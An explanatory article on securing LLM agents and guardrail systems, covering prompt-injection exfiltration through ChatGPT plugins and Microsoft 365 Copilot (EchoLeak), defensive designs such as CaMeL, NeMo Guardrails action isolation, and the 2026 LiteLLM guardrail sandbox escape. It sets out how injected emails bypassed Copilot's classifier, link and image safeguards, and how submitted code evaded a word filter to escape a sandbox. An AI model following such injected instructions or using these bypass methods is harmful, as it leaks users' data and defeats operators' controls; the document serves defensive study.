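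Both plugins worked as designed. WebPilot opened the addresses it received, and Zapier's plugin read the mail of a user who had given it permission. ChatGPT was the confused deputy, because it used the victim's permission to follow instructions from a web page. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called the attack the first working example he had seen of an injection that used ChatGPT plugins to take private data. Rehberger pointed out that anyone who could add text to the page, such as a person leaving a comment, could do the same without owning it.

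Any action that lets a model choose a web address can send information out, even if its only purpose is to fetch a page. Every request sends the address to someone's server, and the address can contain data. This was true of WebPilot, which a developer might have considered read-only because it didn't send email or change anything in the user's accounts.

Zapier responded by requiring users to confirm requests while logged in. Rehberger stressed that the login was essential, because without it an attacker could have written text telling ChatGPT to open a confirmation link that appeared in the chat. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, Saif, a plugin developer, complained that having to approve each request on Zapier's website made the plugin worse to use. Requiring human approval for other outward actions involves the same trade-off between security and convenience.

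### EchoLeak

The victim in Rehberger's demonstration had to ask ChatGPT to open a particular page. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, didn't require the victim to do anything unusual.

Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use an organisation's Copilot, but they can email its employees. Researchers at Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato Networks, discovered a flaw in Copilot that made such emails dangerous. Their account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), describes an email containing instructions that sat in an employee's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it to answer a question. Copilot then followed the instructions, took sensitive information from the other material it was using, and put it in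 the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the researchers got past each of them:

- A classifier screened emails for injections, but this email read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but failed to recognise some ways of writing them.
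- An allow-list restricted where the browser could load images from, but it included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses on request.

The flaw could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved. Ravia believes no administrator setting could have prevented it. Reddy and Gujral note in *EchoLeak* that the attacker needed only one email and no account with the victim's organisation. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

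Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged program to reach protected data, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Running Copilot in the employee's context did not help, because although Copilot read only data the employee was entitled to read, a stranger's email could control what happened to that data.

Microsoft fixed the gaps that the researchers found, but attackers may find others. After a similar attack on ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped the model from adding data to web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that a researcher then got around the restriction.

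### Keeping untrusted text from choosing the action

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They suggest building more limited systems, designed so that untrusted text a model has read cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that work towards this, the simplest of which is the action-selector.

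In the action-selector pattern, a developer writes a fixed list of actions and the model only picks from it. The results of an action never go back to the model, so text in those results can't influence what it does next. One of the paper's case studies is a furniture retailer's chatbot that compares each customer's message with an allow-list of requests and carries out the closest match if it is similar enough. An attacker may still be able to steer the chatbot to the wrong entry, but the developer has presumably included only requests that are safe to carry out. The chatbot also refuses any reasonable request that the developer didn't think of.

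NeMo Guardrails can work in a similar way if a developer writes a flow for every permitted request. The protection disappears if the model can generate its own next step, so an operator who wants it has to make sure that no outward action can start that way. Fixing the choice of action also doesn't help much if the model can still fill in parameters such as the recipient.

The plan-then-execute pattern allows more flexibility. The model reads the user's request and writes a list of actions before it sees any other data, and the system then carries out only the actions on that list. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss, and a malicious calendar entry can't add a third step.

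Untrusted text in the calendar could change what the email says, because the calendar's contents go into the body. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that such text may influence who receives the email in some tasks. To "notify my regular collaborators", for example, the assistant has to work out the addresses from the user's data after making its plan.

Plan-then-execute also doesn't protect against an injection in the user's own request, because the plan comes from that request. This is a serious limitation for a public chatbot, where the user may be the attacker. Plan-then-execute therefore suits an assistant for the shop's staff better than a bot for its customers.

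### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defense that combines a fixed plan with controls on where data can go. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no access to tools. Ordinary software passes values between them, so the privileged model can refer to a piece of text by name without seeing its contents.

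In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a small program. If a member of the shop's staff asked an assistant to send the supervisor a summary of the day's complaints, the program might look like this:

```text
complaints = read_complaints(today)
summary    = quarantined_model("summarise these", complaints)
send_email(to=supervisor, body=summary)
```

One complaint might contain an instruction to send the summary to a different address. This may cause the quarantined model to write a misleading summary, but the model can't send anything, and the program already specifies the recipient.

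CaMeL also labels each value with its source, and the labels follow the data through the program. Before a tool runs, CaMeL checks the labels against a security policy. A policy could allow emails to an address the user supplied but block emails to an address taken from a complaint. A strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as when a complaint's contents determine which branch of the program runs.

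Willison called CaMeL a welcome exception after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection. Li and colleagues write that in its original AgentDojo evaluation, almost no attacks succeeded and task completion was high. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two attacks that succeeded. In one, the user had told the agent to act on a document's payment instructions, a case CaMeL doesn't claim to defend against. The other counted as a success only because the benchmark treated quoting a hotel review word for word as a successful attack.

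### What later tests found

Later tests confirm that CaMeL can block attacks, but they found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Choi and colleagues ran it in strict mode on 96 AgentDojo tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) used AgentDojo's 21 team-chat tasks with four recent models, and Li and colleagues wrote 60 new, more open-ended tasks.

| Test | Comparison | Tasks completed in the comparison | Tasks completed with CaMeL's policies on |
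|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | No added defence | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, four models | CaMeL with policies off | 13 to 17 of 21 | 4 to 6 of 21 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | No added defence | 53.3% | 0% |

In strict mode, CaMeL stopped all the false-data attacks that Choi and colleagues tried, including a kind that had succeeded about half the time against the undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on.

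Much of that protection comes from CaMeL's policies, which also make it so restrictive. With the policies off, the false-data attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time in tests by Choi and colleagues. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. In CaMeL's normal mode, the false-data attacks still succeeded 23.1% of the time, which Choi and colleagues traced to a bug that dropped some of the labels.

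The figures for completed tasks need careful interpretation. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer as well as its tool calls, so their version may be stricter than the original. Li and colleagues designed all their tasks to require the agent to change its plan along the way, but CaMeL fixes its plan at the start. They count only 6 such tasks among the 97 in AgentDojo. Their finding that no attack succeeded against CaMeL is weak evidence that it is secure, because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker few opportunities.

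Still, real work often requires a change of plan. A website may ask the user to log in before paying, or a service may email a code that the agent has to enter. Planning for every possibility is difficult. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the approach to agents that operate desktop software, where the plan usually needs a separate fallback for each screen that might appear. CaMeL is also more expensive to run. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the chunks of text that providers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

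Other systems leave the agent more useful. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools and parameters the agent may use. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Progent's developers reported that it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completed tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. But Choi and colleagues found that 22.2% of the false-data attacks still succeeded against it, and GPT-4o completed only 6.7% of Li and colleagues' tasks with Progent on.

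In the most favourable recent result, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents which track where data comes from could complete the same share of AgentDojo tasks with fewer human approvals. One reason is that these agents can keep untrusted text out of the model's context, which avoids some policy violations that would require a person to step in.

### Applying this to a guardrail

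These drawbacks matter less for a guardrail than for a general-purpose assistant. A guardrail that alerts a supervisor does the same thing each time, so its developer can write the plan in advance. An assistant needs a model to write the plan because it has to handle requests that nobody foresaw.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a gap in CaMeL, which is that it trusts the user's first prompt. In a public chatbot, that prompt may come from an attacker. Having the developer write the plan avoids this gap, because a customer's message then can't change which actions the plan contains.

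The furniture shop's flow already has most of the protection it needs, because the developer has chosen both actions and the recipient, and `check_complaint` returns only a yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend restricting a model's answer like this after it has read untrusted text, because the worst an injection can then do is produce the wrong answer. The weakness is in the next two lines, which copy the customer's message into the email and the chat post. If the developer replaced the message with a fixed sentence and a case number, the supervisor could read the complaint in the shop's own records, clearly marked as a customer's words. The customer could still control whether the alert went out, but not what it contained.

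## Running actions inside the guardrails server

Suppose the shop's developer changes `email_supervisor` so that it sends only a fixed sentence and a case number. Customers then have little to misuse, but the function may still contain bugs. Unless the shop has set up an actions server, NeMo Guardrails runs the function inside the guardrails server's own process, where a serious bug could expose far more than a mailbox.

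Developers can end up running actions inside the guardrails server without choosing to. NVIDIA's *Registering Custom Actions* lists the `actions.py` file as the method for "standard configurations" and the actions server as the method for "distributed systems". A developer who follows only the standard method gets in-process execution. The actions server setting also applies to one guardrails configuration at a time, according to NVIDIA's *Server Guide*, so a company with several bots may have moved some bots' actions to the actions server and forgotten the others.

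### From the flow to the result

Without an actions server, the shop's email goes out in six steps:

1. The server loads the shop's configuration. A component called the dispatcher searches `actions.py` for functions with the `@action` tag and keeps a register of them by name.
2. A customer reports an injury, and the flow reaches the line `execute email_supervisor`. The runtime creates an event that contains the action's name and parameters.
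3. The runtime adds any special parameters that the function asks for, such as the history of the conversation.
4. The dispatcher finds the name in its register and calls the function, which logs in to the mail service and sends the email.
5. The function finishes, and the dispatcher hands back its result with a status.
6. The runtime posts back the result in a second event, as NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.v1_0.runtime.runtime* describes, and moves on to the post to the staff chat.

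The flow calls the function within the same program, without a network request, so no separate program can block the call or limit what the function does.

When Python loads a file, it runs any lines outside a function. A harmful line of this kind in `actions.py`, or in a library that the file imports, can therefore take effect before any customer sends a message or any rail runs.

NVIDIA notes that waiting for an action delays only the user whose message started it. But if an action crashes the process or uses up the server's memory, every customer loses both the bot and its rails.

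A start event makes the runtime run an action, so security depends partly on who can create one. In release 0.24.0 and later, the chat endpoint of NVIDIA's server rejects internal event messages before dispatching any action. Operators of older releases should check whether their servers accept such messages from outside.

### What code in one process shares

A process is a running program. The operating system keeps processes apart, so a fault in a web browser doesn't normally reveal what is open in the spreadsheet program beside it. There is no such barrier inside a single process, and an action shares five things with the rest of the guardrails server:

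- Memory contains whatever the program is working on, which here includes customers' conversations, the rails and the connection to the model. Python code can read and change objects that other parts of the same program created.
- Environment variables often contain keys. NVIDIA tells developers to put their OpenAI key in one, and a built-in rail for an outside security service reads its address and application ID from two more. Any function can read them all with a line of code.
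- Files on the server include the folder with the rails and the action code. An action can read whatever the server can read, and may be able to change it too.
- Network access is the same for all the code. If the server can reach a company database that is closed to the internet, so can an action that only needs the mail service.
- Operating-system permissions belong to the account that the server runs under. If that account can start other programs or delete files, an action can as well.

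NVIDIA intends some of this sharing. Its *Action Parameters Reference* lists six special parameters, which a function receives just by naming them. They include the conversation's context and history, the model itself and the full configuration. NVIDIA's examples use them to call the model from inside an action or list the active rails. When there is no actions server, any action can receive them. Developers can also register other resources for actions to share, such as a database connection.

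Leaving the special parameters out of a function doesn't remove its access to the objects they provide, because code in the same process can find those objects in memory in other ways. Rules about network access have a similar weakness. NVIDIA's *Outbound HTTP in Actions* tells developers to use the framework's own web client, which by default verifies certificates and doesn't follow redirects. This is sensible advice, but an action can bypass the client by opening its own connection.

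### Why sharing a process reduces security

One reason to run actions elsewhere is that a flawed action could expose what the guardrails server holds. The server usually needs a key for the model, which a thief could use to run up charges on the shop's account. It also holds the rails, which are easier to evade once someone has read them, and it handles every conversation. The *Server Guide*, an older document, describes optional storage that keeps conversations indefinitely and has no clean-up mechanism. One server can run several configurations, so a flaw in the shop's email action could also expose the keys of an unrelated bot that the company runs for its staff. Less is at risk if the server runs only one bot and stores no conversations.

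Action code is also a likely place for a flaw. It handles text from strangers and often passes it to libraries that the operator didn't write. The built-in checks handle the same text, but many organisations use them, so someone is more likely to have noticed a flaw in them than in the shop's `actions.py`, which perhaps only one person has read.

Suppose the shop's developer goes back to including the customer's message in the emails and, to make them look better, uses a template library, which fills in the blanks in a standard letter. It is safe to give the library the message as the value for a blank. If the developer instead pastes the message into the template itself, the library may treat certain symbols in it as commands. Security engineers call this template injection, and with some libraries it lets whoever wrote the message run code on the server.

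How much the attacker gains depends on the flaw. If a bug only makes the email function fail, the shop misses an alert, but a bug that lets an attacker run code gives them everything in the list above, because their code has the server's memory, secrets and permissions.

With that access, an attacker could send all the environment variables to their own machine in one request. They could also change the rails while the server is running. The flow finds `check_complaint` by name, and according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.action_dispatcher*, a new function registered under an existing name replaces the old one by default. The attacker's replacement could then return any verdict, and the server's records would still show that the check had run and succeeded. Restarting the server would undo the replacement, unless the attacker had also changed the files in the configuration folder.

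A cruder attacker could crash the server to stop the checks. Depending on how the shop's application handles the failure, the bot might then keep answering customers without any guardrails.

This argument concerns the damage a flaw can do and doesn't show that such flaws are common. Moving the email function to another machine would not fix the template mistake. NVIDIA makes a similarly modest claim for the actions server, listing security isolation as a benefit because a separate process helps by "limiting the impact of potentially unsafe code".

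In-process execution also conflicts with part of NVIDIA's security guidelines, which say that each key should be accessible only to the internal service that uses it. In a shared process, the chat action, the word filter and any library that either of them loads can access the mail password. The guidelines also require keys to be hidden from the model, and a key in an environment variable meets that requirement as long as nobody puts it in a prompt.

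### When the code works but someone misuses it

An action can do harm even if its code has no flaws. For example, a customer could put a fake IT notice into the shop's original alert without gaining access to the server's memory. The function would send the same email if it ran on another machine.

The remedies for misuse don't help much against code execution, either. Fixing the recipient and the wording only limits what a customer can do through `email_supervisor`, and an attacker who can run code in the server can take the mail password and email anyone without using that function.

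An attack that starts as misuse can lead to code execution when an action runs the model's output as a program.

### The 2023 LangChain findings

NVIDIA's red team attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In 2023 it published attacks on three components of LangChain, the framework behind NeMo's ready-made wrappers. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains that each component put the user's request into a prompt, turned the model's answer into a call to another service, and returned the result.

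| Component | Intended use | What an injection could do | Status when NVIDIA published |
|---|---|---|---|
| `llm_math` (CVE-2023-29374) | Solve maths problems by running Python | Run the attacker's code | LangChain had blocked the team's exploit in version 0.0.141 |
| `APIChain` (CVE-2023-32786) | Query a web service | Fetch an address the attacker chose | Apparently still exploitable in version 0.0.193 |
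| `SQLDatabaseChain` (CVE-2023-32785) | Answer questions from a database | Run the attacker's database commands | Apparently still exploitable in version 0.0.193 |

The flaw in `llm_math` was the most serious, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The component was meant to answer questions like "What is the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers?" by running a short Python program written by the model. The red team instead told the model to repeat a piece of code exactly. It did, and the component ran the code. The demonstration only displayed a file's contents, but nearly any other Python program would have worked.

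The `APIChain` attack is known as server-side request forgery. The forged request comes from the server, so it may reach internal systems that the attacker can't contact directly. With `SQLDatabaseChain`, the damage would depend on what the component's database account can read or change.

Several people had found the `llm_math` flaw independently. Someone reported it publicly to LangChain on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested an official vulnerability number at the end of March, citing the flaw's severity and the lack of an immediate fix. It reported the other two flaws on 20 April. LangChain then removed all three components from its core library, although developers could still import them from older versions.

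The weakness in these old cases was in the component, which would run whatever the model wrote, so the only protection was the chance that the model would refuse. The team used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, and a current model might refuse such a request.

The LangChain findings matter for guardrails because a developer can register a LangChain component as an action, although none of the three components is among NeMo's ten wrappers. Without an actions server, a registered component like `llm_math` would run model-written code in the guardrails server. NeMo's Wolfram Alpha action avoids this danger by sending the problem to another company's computers, though the operator gives up some privacy.

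Developers can also recreate these weaknesses in their own actions. NVIDIA's instructions for registering actions include two short code examples, one that fetches any web address it receives and one that passes any query to a database. They are meant to show how actions can share a connection, and they would be reasonably safe in a flow that supplied a fixed address or query. If the model supplied the address or query, they would have the same weaknesses as `APIChain` and `SQLDatabaseChain`.

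In 2025 advice, NVIDIA still described running model-written code without enough isolation as one of the most serious and recurring problems its red team found. Developers may start by running such code to draw charts, then extend the method to calculations or database queries. A successful attack can give the attacker access to "the full application environment". Guardrails around the code don't reliably prevent this, because an attacker can disguise a command in several layers of text.

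NVIDIA prefers to replace model-written code with a fixed set of permitted functions, an approach that resembles the action-selector pattern. If an application must run model-written code, NVIDIA says it should run in an isolated sandbox (a restricted environment meant to contain the code), though sandboxes can fail, as one for guardrail code in LiteLLM did in 2026. Under NVIDIA's security guidelines, users should be able to make a model run Python only if they would be allowed to run any command on the machine that executes it, a condition no customer of a public chatbot would meet.

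NeMo Guardrails now has a rail that looks for signs of code, database and template injection. According to NVIDIA's *Agentic Security*, the rail matches text against the kinds of patterns many security teams already use and is meant to supplement other controls. The rail may stop some attacks, but if one gets past it in a shared process, the attacker can still reach everything in that process.

### The case for keeping actions in the process

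In-process execution is easy to set up because it needs only `actions.py`. The operator has one service to install, update and monitor, and a developer who is debugging can follow a message from start to finish in one program.

Many internal checks also need resources in the guardrails process, such as the model for a self-check or the history for a check on the whole conversation. Even if the operator has configured an actions server, what NVIDIA calls system actions still run locally so that they can receive the special parameters. Every installation will therefore run some action code in the same process as the rails, and the operator can only choose where to run the other actions.

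A word filter runs on every message and may finish in a tiny fraction of a second, so a network call could take longer than the check itself. The delay matters much less for an email to a supervisor, because sending it already requires contacting an outside mail service, and one more short call inside the company's network would add little time.

The best argument against running actions on a second server is that somebody has to secure it. An actions server runs whichever of its actions a request names, and NVIDIA tells operators to add authentication between it and the guardrails server. Without that authentication, anyone who can reach the actions server on the network can run the shop's actions without passing any rail. A small team may struggle to secure two servers as well as it could secure one. The second server would also receive the customer's text whenever an action needed it,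 so the text could leak from there too.

Even so, NVIDIA's advice for production is that the separate server is "optional but highly recommended".

### When in-process execution is defensible

Running actions inside the guardrails server is easy to defend for a prototype on a developer's own computer, with made-up customer data and keys the developer can easily revoke. It is also reasonable in production for an internal check such as a word filter, which gains little from a separate server, as long as the check is only a few lines of reviewed code and doesn't use outside libraries.

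For an outward action, the operator should assume that the code has a serious flaw and list everything an attacker would get by exploiting it. With the fixed sentence restored, the shop's `email_supervisor` handles no customer text, so an attack through it is unlikely. The losses would also be fairly limited if the server runs only this bot, stores no old conversations and has a mail password that works only for an alerts account. The attacker would still get the model key and any conversations in progress, but a small shop might accept that risk.

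The case for running an action inside the guardrails server is much weaker if the action opens customers' attachments, runs queries the model wrote or depends on a connector that nobody maintains. It is also weak if several teams share the server, because each team then relies on the others' code.

`post_to_team_chat` is harder to judge because its key gives access to the shop's account with an automation service, which may also connect to customer records and the order system. While that key is in the guardrails server's environment, a flaw in any other action could expose it. The action's own code may be as safe as the email action's, since it can send the same fixed sentence.

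## A guardrail sandbox that failed: LiteLLM in 2026

In February 2026, researchers found that guardrail code in LiteLLM could escape its sandbox and expose every key in the program. LiteLLM runs some guardrail code in the same process that holds its operator's keys, and it used the sandbox to separate the code from the keys.

### What LiteLLM does

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway from BerriAI. A company's applications send all their model requests to the gateway in one format, and it forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic or any of about a hundred other providers. This lets the company keep its keys in one place, track spending and apply the same guardrails to every application. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million downloads a month. If the furniture shop used LiteLLM, the gateway would do much the same job as NVIDIA's guardrails server.

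An administrator can add a check by writing a short Python function, as LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* explains. The function receives the text of a message and details such as the user's ID, and returns a decision to allow, block or change the message. One sample function blocks any message that contains a US social security number.

LiteLLM also supplies helper functions for common jobs such as making web requests. Another sample uses the web-request helper to send each message to an outside moderation service, and the shop could use it to post alerts in its staff chat. A custom-code guardrail can therefore act on outside systems as well as run internal checks.

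LiteLLM has a second kind of user-written guardrail with a similar name. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* describes an ordinary Python file that can import any software. A developer has to put that file on the server, whereas custom code can arrive over the network through the gateway's administrative interface, so a sandbox is more important for custom code.

### A sandbox inside the program and a separate process

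A sandbox inside a program blocks the code it runs from using dangerous functions, such as those that open files or start other programs. These functions remain in the process's memory because the rest of the program needs them, so the sandbox has to block every path to them. This is difficult in Python, where running code can inspect and change much of the language's internals.

If the code runs in a separate process, the operating system keeps it out of the gateway's memory, even if the code can use every feature of Python. The operator still has to limit what else the process can reach, because a new process normally runs under the same account as the program that started it and receives a copy of that program's environment variables, which may include the keys.

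Another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, shows why those limits matter. A feature for testing connections to tool servers ran any command a user supplied, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). The command ran as a separate process but with the gateway's privileges, so an attacker could still steal the stored keys. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

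### How the code escaped

LiteLLM lets administrators test a custom-code guardrail on a sample message before they switch it on. The security company X41 D-Sec found a way to escape the sandbox this feature uses and described it in *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026). The flaw is now known as CVE-2026-40217.

The sandbox relied on a word filter that rejected any submitted code containing forbidden terms. X41 D-Sec got past it with code that assembled the forbidden names from harmless fragments as it ran, so the names never appeared in the text the filter searched.

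The submitted code then used a web-request helper to reach the functions that the sandbox withheld. LiteLLM's developers had defined the helper outside the sandbox, and a Python function keeps a link to the environment where it was defined. The code followed that link to Python's unrestricted functions and could then run any command on the server.

Removing the helper would have closed this path but not made the sandbox safe. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports a simpler weakness in the feature that installs guardrails for live use. That feature didn't apply the word filter and left the unrestricted functions available, so an attacker didn't need a helper.

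Code that escaped the sandbox had the same permissions as the gateway. In LiteLLM's default Docker image (a ready-made package for running the software), the gateway runs as root, the account with full administrative rights. Docker normally isolates a program from the rest of the machine, so the escaped code wouldn't automatically have root access to the whole computer, but it could read the gateway's secrets and change its files.

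### Who could reach the flaw

To use this flaw, an attacker had to submit code through the administrative interface, which normally requires an administrator's key. A customer typing into the shop's chat window could not have used it, because LiteLLM passes a chat message to the guardrail as data and doesn't run it as code. The case is therefore poor evidence that prompt injection can take over a gateway. NVIDIA's attack on `llm_math` is much closer to that, because there the attacker's text became a program.

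Before version 1.82.0, a user with the lowest ordinary role could bypass the requirement for an administrator's key through a second flaw, CVE-2026-47101, which Obsidian Security discovered. LiteLLM lets ordinary users create their own keys and list the parts of the gateway each key may use. It stored that list without checking it against the user's role, so a user could create a key with access to the guardrail features.

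Version 1.82.0 added a role check that limited those features to administrators. But a third flaw, CVE-2026-47102, let ordinary users make themselves administrators by editing their own user records. LiteLLM didn't release a fix for that flaw until April.

Some operators also made the attack easier by not setting a master key, the gateway's main administrative credential. Without one, LiteLLM could treat anyone who contacted the gateway as an administrator, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026). That advisory covers the live-use weakness, which now has its own CVE number.

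The published severity scores only partly reflect this uncertainty about access. X41 D-Sec gives the sandbox escape 8.7 out of 10, assuming a simple attack that needs only low privileges. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives it 7.5 on the same scale. It rates the attack as requiring high privileges, but most of the difference in score comes from rating the attack as more complex.

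### What the process held

An attacker who escaped the sandbox could take a great deal. Obsidian Security lists the following:

- The master key, which gives its holder control of the gateway.
- The keys for every model provider the company uses. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but the secret that decrypts them is on the same server.
- The username and password for that database.
- Tokens for outside tools, if the gateway also connects models to tools.
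- The conversations passing through the gateway, and any logs it keeps of them.

A guardrail that shares a process with the gateway can expose secrets even without an attack. In a March 2026 incident report, LiteLLM described a logging fault involving custom guardrails. If a guardrail returned the whole request it had received, the gateway could write the sender's API key to its logs in plain text, where anyone with access might read it.

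GitLab and Red Hat disagree about how much weight to give such losses. GitLab scores the live-use weakness at 4.7 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* scores it at 7.2. Red Hat explains that code running inside the gateway's process compromises the whole component, including any secrets the process can reach.

An attacker can also change what passes through the gateway. Obsidian Security demonstrated this with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can run commands on a developer's computer. After the victim typed only "hello", the compromised gateway replaced the model's reply with a request to run the attacker's command. It then altered the information Claude Code's automatic safety check used, so the command appeared acceptable and Claude Code ran it. Because the attacker writes the reply, this attack doesn't depend on the model following malicious instructions, as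 prompt injection does.

### Attacks on decoys

Attackers soon tried to use the flaw. Zenity Labs, a security research group, runs honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers send them. The group's *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the guardrail test feature between 15 April and 24 May 2026.

Of these, 520 were identical probes, all sent on 15 April. Each contained a harmless function that returned a marker. If the marker came back, the sender knew the key worked and the server would run submitted code. Across all 569 requests, Zenity Labs counted 47 different guessed keys, including the example key in LiteLLM's documentation. Another 64 requests had no key.

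The remaining 49 requests included the real attacks, which arrived in May from other addresses. Some of the code tried to copy the server's environment variables, and some tried to run commands. The crudest attacks contained forbidden words, so the filter would have stopped them. Zenity Labs replayed two of the more sophisticated ones on a vulnerable copy of LiteLLM in its lab, and both escaped the sandbox. One returned a fake secret that the researchers had planted.

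These figures show that people looked for vulnerable gateways and had working attack code. Every recorded request went to a decoy, so the figures don't show whether anyone broke into a real company this way. A guessed key works only where an operator has kept a default or obvious one, and we can't tell from the data how many had. CISA's assessment of 15 June, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026), lists a proof of concept for the flaw but no active exploitation.

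### Nine weeks to a repair

LiteLLM acknowledged X41 D-Sec's report on 18 February, and a stable release with a new sandbox came out on 22 April.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 February | X41 D-Sec finds the sandbox escape |
| 18 February | LiteLLM acknowledges the report and expects a fix by the end of the next week |
| 19 February | Obsidian Security reports its own findings |
| 24 February | LiteLLM merges a first repair, but attackers can still evade the word filter |
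| 24 March | A supply-chain attack hits LiteLLM, which then pauses releases for a week |
| 8 April | X41 D-Sec publishes the flaw, with no complete patch available |
| 15 April | LiteLLM merges the new sandbox |
| 22 April | LiteLLM releases stable version 1.83.10, which includes it |
| 25 April | Version 1.83.14 closes the last of the linked flaws |

In the March attack, a criminal group published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the main public repository for Python software. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* explains that the company used the pause to investigate and to rebuild its release system. The pause probably contributed to the delay, but LiteLLM had already missed its estimate by almost a month. X41 D-Sec published when it did because it had notified a mailing list for Linux distributors that limits how long members keep a flaw secret.

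For the two weeks before the stable release, operators had to protect themselves. X41 D-Sec advised them to block the test feature, keep the administrative interface away from untrusted networks, restrict the master key to trusted administrators and stop running the gateway as root.

The repair is in version 1.83.10, although some sources give 1.83.11. LiteLLM's *v1.83.10*, the release notes for that version, lists the new sandbox among its changes, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) also gives 1.83.10. The text of OSV's entry gives 1.83.11, but its list of affected versions ends at 1.83.9. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) contains the same mismatch. "1.83.11" looks like an error that one database copied from another.

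LiteLLM's developers merged the fix into their code on 15 April, which Zenity Labs gives as the date it shipped. NewReleases shows the change in a nightly build of 1.83.9, an early version for testing, but operators who install only stable releases had to wait until 22 April. The 520 probes arrived a week before most operators could install the fix.

LiteLLM now plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws privately before it publishes them. It argues that attackers can use AI agents to turn a public patch into an attack before users have upgraded. The probes of 15 April only weakly support this argument because, although they came on the day of the public merge, X41 D-Sec's working example had already been public for a week.

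Operators should install at least version 1.83.14, because 1.83.10 still contains part of the flaw in user-created keys. Some may run LiteLLM without realising it, because other products include it. The MITRE record lists affected Red Hat products, including versions of Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI.

### What a separate process would have changed

The new sandbox uses RestrictedPython, a library that permits only part of the Python language and checks the code's structure as well as its wording. This makes it much stronger than a word filter. LiteLLM has also added a time limit for each run and now blocks the web-request helpers from contacting internal addresses unless the operator permits it.

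However, RestrictedPython is still a sandbox inside the program. According to LiteLLM's documentation, ordinary guardrail functions run on a worker thread, which is part of the same process and shares its memory. Anyone who escapes the new sandbox could again reach the gateway's keys.

The 2026 escape would have done far less damage if the guardrail code had run in a separate process, with its own restricted account and none of the gateway's keys. The attacker could still have read any messages sent to the guardrail for checking and tampered with its verdicts, but would have needed another flaw to reach the provider keys, the database or other applications' conversations.

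LiteLLM had other such flaws, some unrelated to guardrail code. ITPro reports one, CVE-2026-59823, that let any user redirect the gateway's requests to their own server and capture a provider's key. Obsidian Security notes that administrators can still have the gateway start tool servers as programs on its own machine. It considers this a trade-off rather than a bug, and advises operators to treat administrator rights as access to the whole server. Isolating the guardrails would therefore do little to stop an attacker who already had an administrator's key.

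LiteLLM already supports guardrails that run outside the gateway. Through its generic guardrail interface, the gateway sends the content to a separate web service, whose documented reply contains only a verdict, a reason and any edited text or images. The operator can run that service on another machine, without the gateway's keys. LiteLLM's *貢獻防護欄內容*, from a Chinese-language copy of the documentation, says that a team registering its own guardrail must use this interface and get an administrator's approval. The team's code therefore never runs inside the gateway.

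## What a separate actions server protects and what it does not

NVIDIA's actions server works much like LiteLLM's outside guardrail service, but it receives the name of an action to run instead of content to check. Moving an action to this server can protect the guardrails server from a flaw in the action's code. It does much less to protect the people who receive the shop's emails, because the actions server runs harmful requests as well as proper ones.

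### The setting, the endpoints and a request

An operator starts the actions server with one command, and by default it uses port 8001. One line in a guardrails configuration then gives its address:

```yaml
actions_server_url: "http://localhost:8001"
```

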